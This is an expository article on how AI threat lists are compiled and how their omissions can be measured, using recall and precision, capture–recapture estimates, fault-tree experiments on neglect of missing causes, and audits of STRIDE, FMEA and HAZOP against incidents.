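# Structured scanning methods and blind spots in identifying novel AI threat models

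## What is a missed threat, and how can omissions be counted?

AI threat identification means listing the ways artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Companies, regulators and researchers use the lists to decide what to test before a system is released, which safeguards to build and what incidents to watch for. Engineers, doctors, conservation scientists and intelligence analysts have long made similar lists. To avoid missing important items, they use checklists, step-by-step hazard analysis, organised searches for early warning signs, and panels of people with different backgrounds. It is harder to establish whether these methods reduce omissions than whether they find real threats, because an auditor can look up what became of each item on a list but has nothing to look up for the items that are missing.

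### Kinds of list and ways of making them

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, and with what result. For example, a man copies a colleague's photographs from social media, uses an image generator to turn them into nude pictures and posts them online, and the colleague is harassed and perhaps loses her job. "Non-consensual intimate imagery", the usual name for such pictures, is only a category. A threat taxonomy is an organised list of such categories, which people use as a reference when they assess AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places intimate imagery under malicious use, along with scams, fraud and blackmail.

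A checklist is a fixed set of items that an assessor goes through one by one. For an image generator, it might include the question "Can users upload photographs of real people?", which could lead the assessor to the threat, but only if the checklist's author thought to include it. Structured hazard analysis leaves more to the team, who go through a system part by part using fixed prompts about what could go wrong. At the upload step, a prompt such as "wrong input" might lead someone to think of a stranger's photograph.

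Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of issues that are not yet widely recognised, usually followed by expert scoring. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which gathers further signals about an issue already identified. Finding a forum where users trade software that digitally undresses people in photographs would be exploratory. Tracking complaints about such software each month would be issue-centred, and is unlikely to uncover an omission because the issue is already on the list. An expert panel is a group of specialists who propose threats or judge others' proposals. Many panels use the Delphi method, in which members answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and may revise their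 answers after reading their colleagues' responses.

### Three ways to miss a threat

After an unpleasant surprise, people say the experts missed the threat. They may mean that nobody thought of it, that somebody named it but the group dropped it when ranking threats, or that it was on the list but nobody acted on it.

An omission here is a real threat that is missing from a list when people make it. For example, the assessors of an early image generator might discuss copyright and political disinformation but never consider that a user might upload a colleague's photograph. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, points out that this failure is serious because a hazard that nobody identifies can bypass the rest of the risk management process, including its safeguards. Nobody scores it, tests for it or assigns it to anyone. A group has a blind spot when it keeps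 omitting the same kind of threat for an identifiable reason.

Someone who compares a scan's published shortlist with later events will mistake a threat that the group discussed and discarded during ranking for one that it never considered. Wintle and colleagues report that the final list of an expert horizon scan tends to hold around 10–30% of the items that participants put forward. Much of that cutting is deliberate, because a busy policy-maker may have time for only 15 or 20 half-page summaries. Keeping the long list makes it possible to tell the two kinds of omission apart. The organisers of a scan of Antarctic research priorities, for example, put all of the roughly 1,000 questions they received into a public database, along with the 80 they selected.

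Fake intimate imagery is now mainly a case of the third problem, listing a threat without doing much about it. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a well-documented harm, but find that it gets less emphasis in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies state which severe risks they track and what they do when those risks rise. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. This is partly a choice of scope, and a company may deal with abusive images under its ordinary usage rules instead. More brainstorming would not help, because everyone concerned already knows of the threat.

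Better search methods can reduce omissions, but they can do little to stop a committee from cutting a threat or a company from shelving it. An evaluation that counts all three together will attribute other people's later decisions to the search.

### Recall and precision

Two ratios describe how well a method finds threats. Recall is the share of real threats that the method found, and precision is the share of the threats on its list that proved real or valid:

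recall = real threats listed ÷ all real threats

precision = real threats listed ÷ all threats listed

The omission rate is one minus recall. Suppose a team lists 20 threats, 15 of them prove real, and 60 real threats exist. Precision is 75% (15 of 20) and recall is 25% (15 of 60). An auditor who follows up only the 20 listed threats will report that three-quarters of them proved real, which sounds like success, but won't find the 45 that the team omitted. Most retrospective audits check only the listed threats.

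Raising one of the two ratios can also lower the other. A team that writes down everything it can imagine will probably raise its recall and lower its precision, and a panel that strikes out whatever seems implausible does the opposite. For severe threats, an omission is worse than a false entry, because a false entry wastes some hours of analysis while an omission may leave people with no defence. This is a reason to put recall first, up to the point where the list grows so long that nobody reads it.

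Recall also determines how reassuring an empty result is. In red-teaming, a group plays the attacker and searches a system for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. An empty result is reassuring if the search usually finds nine flaws in ten, but means very little if it usually finds one in ten. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sets a more modest standard than a percentage, which is that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which "remain uninvestigated".

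### What to count omissions against

Precision is easier to calculate than recall because its denominator is the list being evaluated, whereas the denominator of recall is the set of all real threats, which nobody has. Researchers therefore substitute a reference list of threats and count omissions against it, and their choice of list affects the result a good deal.

Later incidents are the most natural reference list for counting omissions, because whatever has happened was certainly a real threat. But the list omits threats that have yet to materialise, those that safeguards stopped (perhaps because somebody had listed them), and those that victims kept to themselves. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, note that even by the time a system is retired, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard. AI systems are much earlier in their lives, and incident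 reporting for them is patchy. For the most catastrophic threats, the list is close to empty.

An expert catalogue includes threats that have not happened yet, but it lacks whatever its compilers missed, so a team with the same blind spots will get an excellent score. The number of omissions also depends on the catalogue's scope. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, among other things, whereas Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A team that overlooked copyright would have an omission when checked against the 2025 edition, but possibly not when checked against the 2026 edition.

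The remaining option is to have several teams analyse the same system, merge their lists and score each team against the combined list. This is quick and does not depend on accidents having occurred. It cannot reveal threats that every team missed, so as long as the pooled entries are real, a team's score is an upper limit on its true recall.

Caseley and colleagues recount that the safety researcher Suokas applied more than one of these measures to HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a widely used form of structured hazard analysis. HAZOP found 71% of the hazards when checked against accident reports, but scored 89% against the experiment's pooled findings, on a measure Suokas called "coverage". Coverage counts only the pooled hazards that fall within the method's own search pattern, which explains at least part of the higher figure. It leaves out any type of hazard that HAZOP's prompts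 could not lead a team to, so it can show how thoroughly a team applied the method but not which hazards the method is unable to find.

### Strict and lenient matching

Someone must also decide whether entries on two lists describe the same threat. Under strict matching, a threat counts as foreseen only if the list described its mechanism, while lenient matching accepts any broad category that covers it. If a taxonomy lists "malicious use of generated media", the fake nude pictures count as foreseen under lenient matching but not under strict matching, because the entry does not mention private individuals, ordinary photographs or sexual content. Lenient matching tests whether people had a category for the harm once it came, while strict matching is closer to testing whether they could have built a safeguard beforehand.

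Caseley and colleagues encountered this problem with real hazard logs. Two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle or similar mobile platform each kept a log, and independent safety auditors compared them. Some pairs of entries differed only in wording. In other cases, one entry corresponded to several. The first contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, while the second wrote "human error". A lenient auditor would credit the second contractor with all three. Even closely matched entries could differ in meaning. One log had "exposure to excessive noise", which concerns the operator's hearing, and the other had "high audible noise level", which might also mean that the noise reveals the platform's position to an enemy. A few plain hazards, including excessive vibration and inadequate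 ventilation, appeared in only one log.

Hindsight makes lenient matching riskier, because an auditor who knows what happened can easily read a vague entry as a forecast. After a scandal over personal data, for example, the entry "misuse of personal data" can look like a prediction of it. The best protection is to write down the matching rules before looking at the incidents. It also helps if two people match separately, or if the person who judges what an entry means does not know which threats came true. In the defence study, a second auditor repeated the comparison later in the project without seeing the first auditor's results. A study that reports both strict and lenient recall is more useful than one that reports only one of them, since a lenient recall of 90% with a strict recall of 30% would mean that the list named the right broad categories but few of the specific threats.

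### Estimating what nobody listed

A reference list can expose only the omissions that it happens to contain. Capture–recapture is an attempt to go further and estimate how many threats are on no list whatever. Biologists devised the method to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, and when they set their traps again they note how many of the new catch bear a mark. If most do, the population is probably small. With threats, one team's list takes the place of the marked animals and another team's list takes the place of the second catch. The formula is

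N = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists, N₁₂ is the number of threats on both, and N is the estimated total.

In an invented example, team A lists 30 threats and team B lists 25, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 25 ÷ 10 = 75. The combined list has 45 different threats, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither team found.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result in a way that shows the assumption behind it. Of the 30 threats that A found, B found 10 and missed 20. Of the threats that A missed, B found 15 and missed an unknown number, x. The estimate of x depends entirely on the independence assumption, which is that B's chance of finding a threat is the same whether or not A found it. Under that assumption, the ratio of found to missed threats is the same in both groups,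 so 10/20 = 15/x and x is 30.

Now suppose that both teams prepare by reading the same well-known report. Their lists are as long as before, but 20 threats appear on both, so the combined list shrinks to 35 and the estimated total falls to 30 × 25 ÷ 20 = 37.5. Reading the report doesn't change how many threats exist. If there are really 75, the teams have now missed 40 of them, more than before, even though the estimate makes their combined list look almost complete.

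| Invented example | Teams work independently | Teams read the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's list | 30 | 30 |
| Team B's list | 25 | 25 |
| On both lists | 10 | 20 |
| Combined list | 45 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 75 | 37.5 |
| Estimated omissions | 30 | 2.5 |
| True total (assumed) | 75 | 75 |
| True omissions | 30 | 40 |

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* (Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues, 2014) gives four conditions for the method: the lists are independent, cases are matched correctly between them, every case has the same chance of getting onto a list, and the population is closed, with nothing entering or leaving between the counts. The study used a charity's records and official death certificates. With 754 deaths in one source, 241 in the other and only 27 in both, it estimated 6,730 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 4,381 to 9,079.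 The interval is wide largely because the overlap is small, and short lists of AI threats will often have the same problem.

All four conditions are doubtful for AI threats. New capabilities create new threats, so two lists made a year apart do not sample the same population. Loose matching increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If a lenient auditor finds 15 shared threats in the first example instead of 10, the estimated total drops from 75 to 50.

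Unequal chances of discovery distort the estimate even when the teams work separately. Suppose, in another invented case, that 30 of 75 real threats are obvious and 45 are obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team will list 28.5 threats and about 19.7 will appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 41. The estimate leaves out most of the obscure threats, which are the ones a search for novel threats is meant to find.

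Epidemiologists know this bias well from comparing disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to notify severe or chronic cases, and that positive dependence between lists lowers the estimated total and makes reporting seem more complete. In France, the same hospital practitioners often supply both the hospital database and the other registers, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* advises strongly suspecting positive dependence there. An expert who contributes to two AI taxonomies would have the same effect. Dependence can also be negative. If one team covers biology and the other covers cyberattack, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

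These cautions apply to the defence contractors' hazard logs, where Caseley and colleagues used the formula. Halfway through the assessment, the logs held 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, giving an estimated total of 67.5. At the end they held 40 and 41, with 35 in common, giving an estimate of 46.9 against 46 hazards listed. Each contractor therefore appeared to have found at least 85% of the hazards. The analysis had practical value, since the ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions, but it is weaker as a measure of completeness. The contractors worked from the same requirements under the same safety standard and used similar techniques. Caseley and colleagues count this as a reason for confidence, but it is also a reason to expect dependence between the logs, which would make 46.9 too low. Some hazards may also have existed in only one of the two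 designs, which would make the estimate too high. A different auditor did the second comparison, so part of the rise in overlap may come from a difference in how the auditors judged matches.

Software engineering offers better tests, because researchers can use documents whose defects they have already counted. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found that the estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. It recommends a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about two inspectors, provided the aim is only to decide whether to inspect again. In their simulations, a formula by the statistician Chapman that corrects for small-sample bias performed best. It would lower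 the estimate in the invented example with 10 shared threats only from 75 to about 72, so it does not correct for dependence.

They also argue that a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the method estimates a total of 24, they have found 67% but appear to have found 83%. Both figures exceed the 57% the organisation requires, so the document correctly passes. But this depends on the threshold. At 70%, which their study also used, the same underestimate would pass a document that should be sent back. Anyone looking for severe threats would presumably want the higher threshold.

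*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that testing whether lists are independent requires at least three of them. For AI threats, a practical approach would be to collect lists from at least four groups before they read each other's work or a standard taxonomy. Even then, the resulting estimate is best read as a rough minimum, unless the groups had divided the subject between them.

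Some security researchers doubt that the method transfers to their field. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with inputs until it crashes. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the results do not meet the independence assumption. Instead of counting defects, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates what share of users' encounters with defects would involve one not yet found. On artificial data, where the true share was known, the average estimate was never too low. After 25 encounters, it was 29.3%, against a true 27.7%. Overestimating is the safer error. But the measure weights each defect by how often users run into it, so a rare threat adds almost nothing to the total, however much damage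 it would do. This makes the measure better suited to software bugs than to severe AI threats.

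## Why do people overlook what a list leaves out?

A team that has no second list for comparison must judge for itself whether anything important is missing. Psychologists have studied how well people make that judgement, mostly with fault trees, which are diagrams that branch from a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and to trace faults in broken equipment, so a missing branch can mislead them in both tasks.

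### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; reprint of a 1978 paper) describes experiments with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The named branches included more specific causes, such as lights left on with the engine off.

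*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 college students saw the full tree, another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned every group that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and gave this as the reason for the "other" branch. The students then estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure were due to each branch.

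If a branch is removed from a diagram of why cars fail, the share of failures assigned to it should move to "all other problems", because cars still fail for that reason. Students who saw the full diagram assigned 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems", a total of 46.8%. Students whose diagram lacked the first three branches should have assigned about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they assigned 14.0%.

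| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" expected on the pruned tree | "Other" as estimated | "Other" if the removed causes did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

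The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows what people would answer if they forgot the removed causes entirely and divided the full 100% among whatever remained. The first group of students came very close to this, and their figure for the battery, 43.2%, matched the calculation exactly. The second group did slightly better, but still moved only about 28% of the probability that should have gone to "other".

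The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", whereas students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups were small, so chance could explain the difference, though later studies also found that knowledge helps. Even the mechanics gave "other" less than half the probability it should have had.

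A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the overall chance of starting failure to be lower than people who saw the full tree did. If the same happens with AI threats, an assessor with an incomplete list might underestimate both the missing threats and the total danger.

The way the tree grouped causes also mattered. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave it more importance in total, whereas adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Similarly, an AI taxonomy that lists scams, fraud and blackmail separately but puts all malfunctions in a single entry could make misuse look like the larger problem, even if its compilers chose that grouping only for tidiness.

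The experiments had no independent count of why cars fail to start. The expected figures came from the people who saw the full tree, and their estimates may have been wrong too. The experiments therefore show that people's answers depend heavily on what the diagram displays, but not which diagram led to more accurate answers.

### Why the missing branches lose their share

Fischhoff and colleagues' results fit a mental shortcut called availability, in which people judge something to be likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. This often works because common things come to mind easily, but it fails when things are memorable for other reasons. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide and stroke to be about equally common causes of death, though stroke killed about 11 times as many people. In the fault tree, the word "battery" makes people think of flat batteries,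 while "all other problems" doesn't make them think of anything in particular.

The experiment's results could also be due to its design. The instructions described the branches as "major deficiencies", so a student might reasonably have assumed that a competent person had drawn the tree and included the main causes. It may also have been unclear where some causes belonged. The full tree listed defective wiring under ignition, but a student whose tree had no ignition branch might have counted it under the battery.

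Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the cover story was, and they observed separately which causes people thought of and how people sorted causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity in the causes or categories added to it wherever the tree's designer could not remove that ambiguity. Their subjects had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall in "all other". This finding counts against the most charitable reading of the 1978 results, that people were sensibly trusting an expert's diagram.

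A later rival explanation is that the number of categories people consider biases their estimates. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* gives an example. When asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day next week, people think of two possibilities, yes and no, and their estimates move towards one in two. When asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they think of seven days and their estimates move towards one in seven. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes that people typically start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. In its five studies, the bias shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The paper concludes that availability, ambiguity and guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully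 explain the effect.

Equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment either. With four branches on the page, an equal share is 25%. Someone who started there and adjusted too little towards 46.8% would give an estimate between the two figures. All three pruned-tree groups put "other" below 25%, so something else must have lowered their estimates, most likely availability. The two mechanisms probably work together.

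The equal-shares effect seems real, if less uniform than the early papers suggested. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication whose plan was peer reviewed before its results were in, supports the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) models the effect by assuming that people report probabilities that are a compromise between their private beliefs and an even spread over the categories the questioner supplies. On this account, changing the categories changes the answers even though nobody has learned anything.

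### Asking for more causes

If people overlook missing causes because those causes do not come to mind, the obvious remedy is to have them think of some. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same bias in managers and reduced it by having them generate further causes. Someone who has just written down four causes that are not on the tree will find it harder to assume the tree is complete.

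Asking people to think of more causes is not a dependable remedy. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. The first group found it difficult to produce a long list, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments traced this to people who knew relatively little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. They were also less biased to begin with, though not free of the bias.

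Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff found mixed results in a related task, estimating how many members a category has. Listing every example from memory improved people's estimates in one task and made no difference in another, according to *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (Decisions and Designs, 1977), a summary of research for the US Department of Defense. According to the report, listing examples may also raise confidence without improving performance. Explaining the availability bias to people may not help much either, since participants in a study of causes of death, also described in the report, did not make more accurate estimates when told about it.

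The finding about difficulty is a problem for novel AI threats because they are hard to think of by definition, and even specialists know little about the parts of the subject that nobody has explored. A team that struggles for an hour and comes up with two threats may conclude that few are left, when it has learned only that the search is hard.

Generating causes is still useful because the causes can be added to the list. If two of a team's ten new suggestions are real threats, recall has risen, whatever the team believes about how many are left. It therefore makes sense to ask for new threats routinely and to judge the exercise by what it produces. Writing down their own ideas before opening a standard taxonomy probably helps people too, because its categories then can't steer what they remember.

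### From a familiar machine to an unknown threat

The experiments suggest that a checklist reminds people of what it contains and can also lead them to underestimate everything else. In the student data, the starting, ignition and mischief branches together received 39% when they were listed, but "other" rose by only 6.2 percentage points when they were left out. Including a threat in a checklist therefore does much to keep it in view, while omitting it may also make users less likely to feel any need to look further. Security teams using STRIDE, a list of six types of software threat, have likewise been unaware of what they missed.

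That last step, from feeling no need to look further to not looking, is an inference. Participants in the car experiment divided 100 failures among categories and did not have to search for missing causes. The studies measured how large people thought the remainder was, which is different from recall. An assessor might badly underestimate the remainder and still find most of it, perhaps because a supervisor insists on another round of searching.

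Requiring the answers to add up to 100 may also exaggerate the effect, since any share that doesn't go to "other" has to go to a named branch. Threat modellers often list threats without giving them probabilities. The lower overall estimates in the second study suggest that the arithmetic isn't the only cause of the bias, but the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

The larger difference between the fault-tree studies and AI assessment is that drivers forget causes they know, while the first assessors of a new AI capability may never have known the threats they leave out. Most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and would have recognised it at once if somebody had mentioned it. Not knowing could make the problem worse, since a reminder cannot help people recall something they never learned. It could also make people more careful, because they know they understand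 a new technology less well than a car. The fault-tree studies cannot show which effect to expect.

Research on natural hazards weakly supports the first explanation. Slovic and colleagues quote Kates, who studied flood-plain residents in 1962 and blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that people thought worth worrying about. But these residents were failing to imagine larger floods, and a new kind of AI harm may differ from earlier ones in more than size.

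Real omissions also tend to be more complicated than a missing branch. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a route to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. In both cases the engineers knew the parts well but missed a connection between them. An engineer could miss such a connection even in a tree that had a branch for every component. These are anecdotes, chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such omissions happen, but they suggest that restoring missing categories would fix only some of them.

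### What an "other" category can do

Many list-makers add a final entry for everything else to cover what they missed. The 1978 trees all had one, but people still neglected what was missing. There is also no simple way to correct for this afterwards. The estimates for "other" were too small by a factor of about 3.3 in the first student group, 2.7 in the second and 2.1 among the mechanics. The factor depends on what the experimenters removed, and outside an experiment nobody has the full tree needed to calculate it.

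An "other" entry is also useless as evidence of foresight, so an auditor should leave it out of the count. Under lenient matching it covers every possible threat, so any list with such an entry would have perfect recall. Because it describes no mechanism, it covers no threats under strict matching, and nobody can test a system for it or design a specific safeguard against it.

A catch-all entry gives people who receive incident reports somewhere to put a case that fits no existing category, so that they don't force it into the nearest one. If several similar cases collect there, the list probably needs a new entry. A catch-all can also justify spending on safeguards that work without knowledge of the mechanism, such as monitoring for unusual behaviour or being able to withdraw a system quickly. People are bad at judging how much a list leaves out, so the amount spent should not depend on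 their impression of it. A better starting point would be to count how many of each year's incidents had no specific entry on the previous year's list, though this would still miss harms that nobody reported.

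## Do checklists and structured hazard analyses find what later goes wrong?

Engineers and hospital staff have compared finished lists of hazards with incident reports, or with catalogues of known threats, and counted what the lists lacked. Most of this work concerns STRIDE, a method for software security; failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries; and HAZOP, the usual method in chemical plants. In most of these counts, teams missed somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the threats.

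### STRIDE and its own catalogue

An analyst using Microsoft's STRIDE method first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between outside parties such as users, the programs that process it and the stores that hold it. The analyst then considers each party, program, store and flow under six threat categories, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Category | What happens | Example for an online newspaper |
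|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a legitimate user or program | A stranger logs in as an editor |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | An attacker rewrites an article |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | A journalist denies deleting a story, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | A competitor copies the subscriber list |
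| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A flood of requests takes the site offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access reserved for others | A subscriber acquires an administrator's powers |

The categories that apply depend on the kind of element. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for users; tampering, disclosure and denial of service for stores and flows; and all six categories for programs. Each pairing of element and category comes with a threat tree, a branching checklist that ends in specific attacks. The analyst works through these attacks, discards any that cannot apply to the system, and writes up the rest.

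In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had ten teams of master's students in computer science apply the technique to a digital publishing system. The teams took part over two years and spent about 25 hours each. Two experts decided which end points of the threat trees applied to the system, then marked each team's report against them. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36.

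The best team found 53 threats, missed two and reported 15 incorrect ones, while the weakest found eight and missed 52. The published counts give a median recall of about 0.26, so the best team raised the average considerably. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They spent about three times as long on a larger diagram, and their average recall was 0.31.

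Among the first ten teams, those that spent more hours did not find more correct threats, although with so few teams only a strong relationship would have shown up. In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. Their impression was that the students struggled with how much there was to check, since the denial-of-service checklist alone had 20 end points. Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more threats. Most students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, even though they had the full list.

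The threats the students missed were all in the catalogue they had to use. The study therefore measures how incompletely people work through a checklist, not whether they find threats outside it. To count as correct, a threat had to correspond to an end point of one of the trees. If a team had thought of a real attack missing from the catalogue, the study's definitions would have required the experts to mark it as an error.

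*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on how well people judge whether a threat is valid. Its answer key also comes from a STRIDE analysis, so it has the same limitation.

### FMEA and hospital incidents

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team draws the steps of a process as a flowchart and asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team scores each way of failing, called a failure mode, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. It then looks for ways to reduce the highest-ranked risks.

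Multiplying the scores can push severe failures down the ranking. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) examines a lung cancer service in which treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity but only 2 on each of the other scales, giving a product of 40. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily during a scan scored 5 for severity, but its product was 400. A team that acted only on the highest products would have identified the worse failure but done nothing about it. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first.

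*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the failures listed by two teams with recorded incidents. The teams came from two English teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust, and both analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents, and 13 of them (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 39% to 77%. The researchers also sent the results to 56 colleagues who had not taken part. Only three replied, but one pointed out further omissions, including failure to check for allergies.

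The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams did their work in 2009, so this did not test foresight. The teams overlooked the failure that colleagues in their own hospitals had reported most often. This is discouraging but easy to remedy, because someone could have read the incident database before the first meeting.

Gilmore and Rowbottom compared 36 failure modes from a hazard analysis with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Thirteen incidents (34%) matched none of the failure modes. Six were delays, three concerned appointment times, and two were missed weekly images. In another, a patient did not hear about a change in the purpose of treatment, and the last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. A team of seven did the analysis, but its facilitator, a physicist, drafted the initial 34 failure modes alone. The group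 removed two and added four, so the list mostly shows what one well-informed person could think of.

Many of the unlisted incidents in both studies were omissions or delays, such as a missed dose, an image that was never taken, or a treatment that started late. A flowchart shows actions, and people reading one may more readily think of an action being done wrongly than of it being skipped. This could be a blind spot of FMEA, though two small audits are weak evidence. The radiotherapy team may also have regarded scheduling as outside a radiation safety analysis.

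*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) compared a German radiotherapy department's existing list of 23 failure modes with staff reports collected over the next 15 months. Of 133 relevant reports, 91 (68%) matched the list.

But one listed failure, a mistake in marking healthy organs on a scan, accounted for 68 of those 91 reports. Eleven of the listed failure modes turned up in the reports, and the safety officers derived 16 new ones from the 42 reports that didn't match. The original list therefore included 11 of 27 types, or about 41%, although some of the new ones are possible contributors to an incident rather than things known to have happened. The count of reports shows how much everyday trouble the list covered. The count of types is more informative for rare and severe threats, because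 a single missing type can matter more than many familiar mishaps.

The 68% may be too high. Staff made a report by pressing either a button that named a listed failure or a separate button for a new issue, and seeing the names may have led them to pick a listed failure that did not fit. The omissions were not trivial, since the new failure modes received risk scores similar to the old ones. In one, a clerk mistypes a birthday, fails to find a returning patient's record and creates a second one. In another, a deep-learning model that outlines tumours marks normal tissue, such as a bleed, as a metastasis.

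Few hospitals check for omissions in this way. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* reviews 18 studies in the hospital care of children and adolescents. Ten studies evaluated their proposed improvements, mostly through audits, and only one of these used incident reports. Four recalculated the risk scores after making changes, which can show progress on the listed failures but can't reveal unlisted ones.

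### When two teams analyse the same process

In an earlier study, Shebl and colleagues compared their two teams' lists. Each team had identified about 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists, so each team found about a third of what the other found. The overlap is usually given as 17%, which is 17 out of all 100 entries, with the shared ones counted twice. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that one team listed 21 causes and the other 32, with ten in common, and that the teams did not agree on the five most important failures.

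From these numbers, the capture–recapture formula estimates a total of about 147 failures, of which the combined list includes 83. The estimate is rough because some failures may have existed in only one of the hospitals and because both teams overlooked omitted doses. Shebl and colleagues counted an incident toward the 59% figure if either team had foreseen it. Since the two teams' lists overlapped so little, one team alone would probably have covered fewer incidents.

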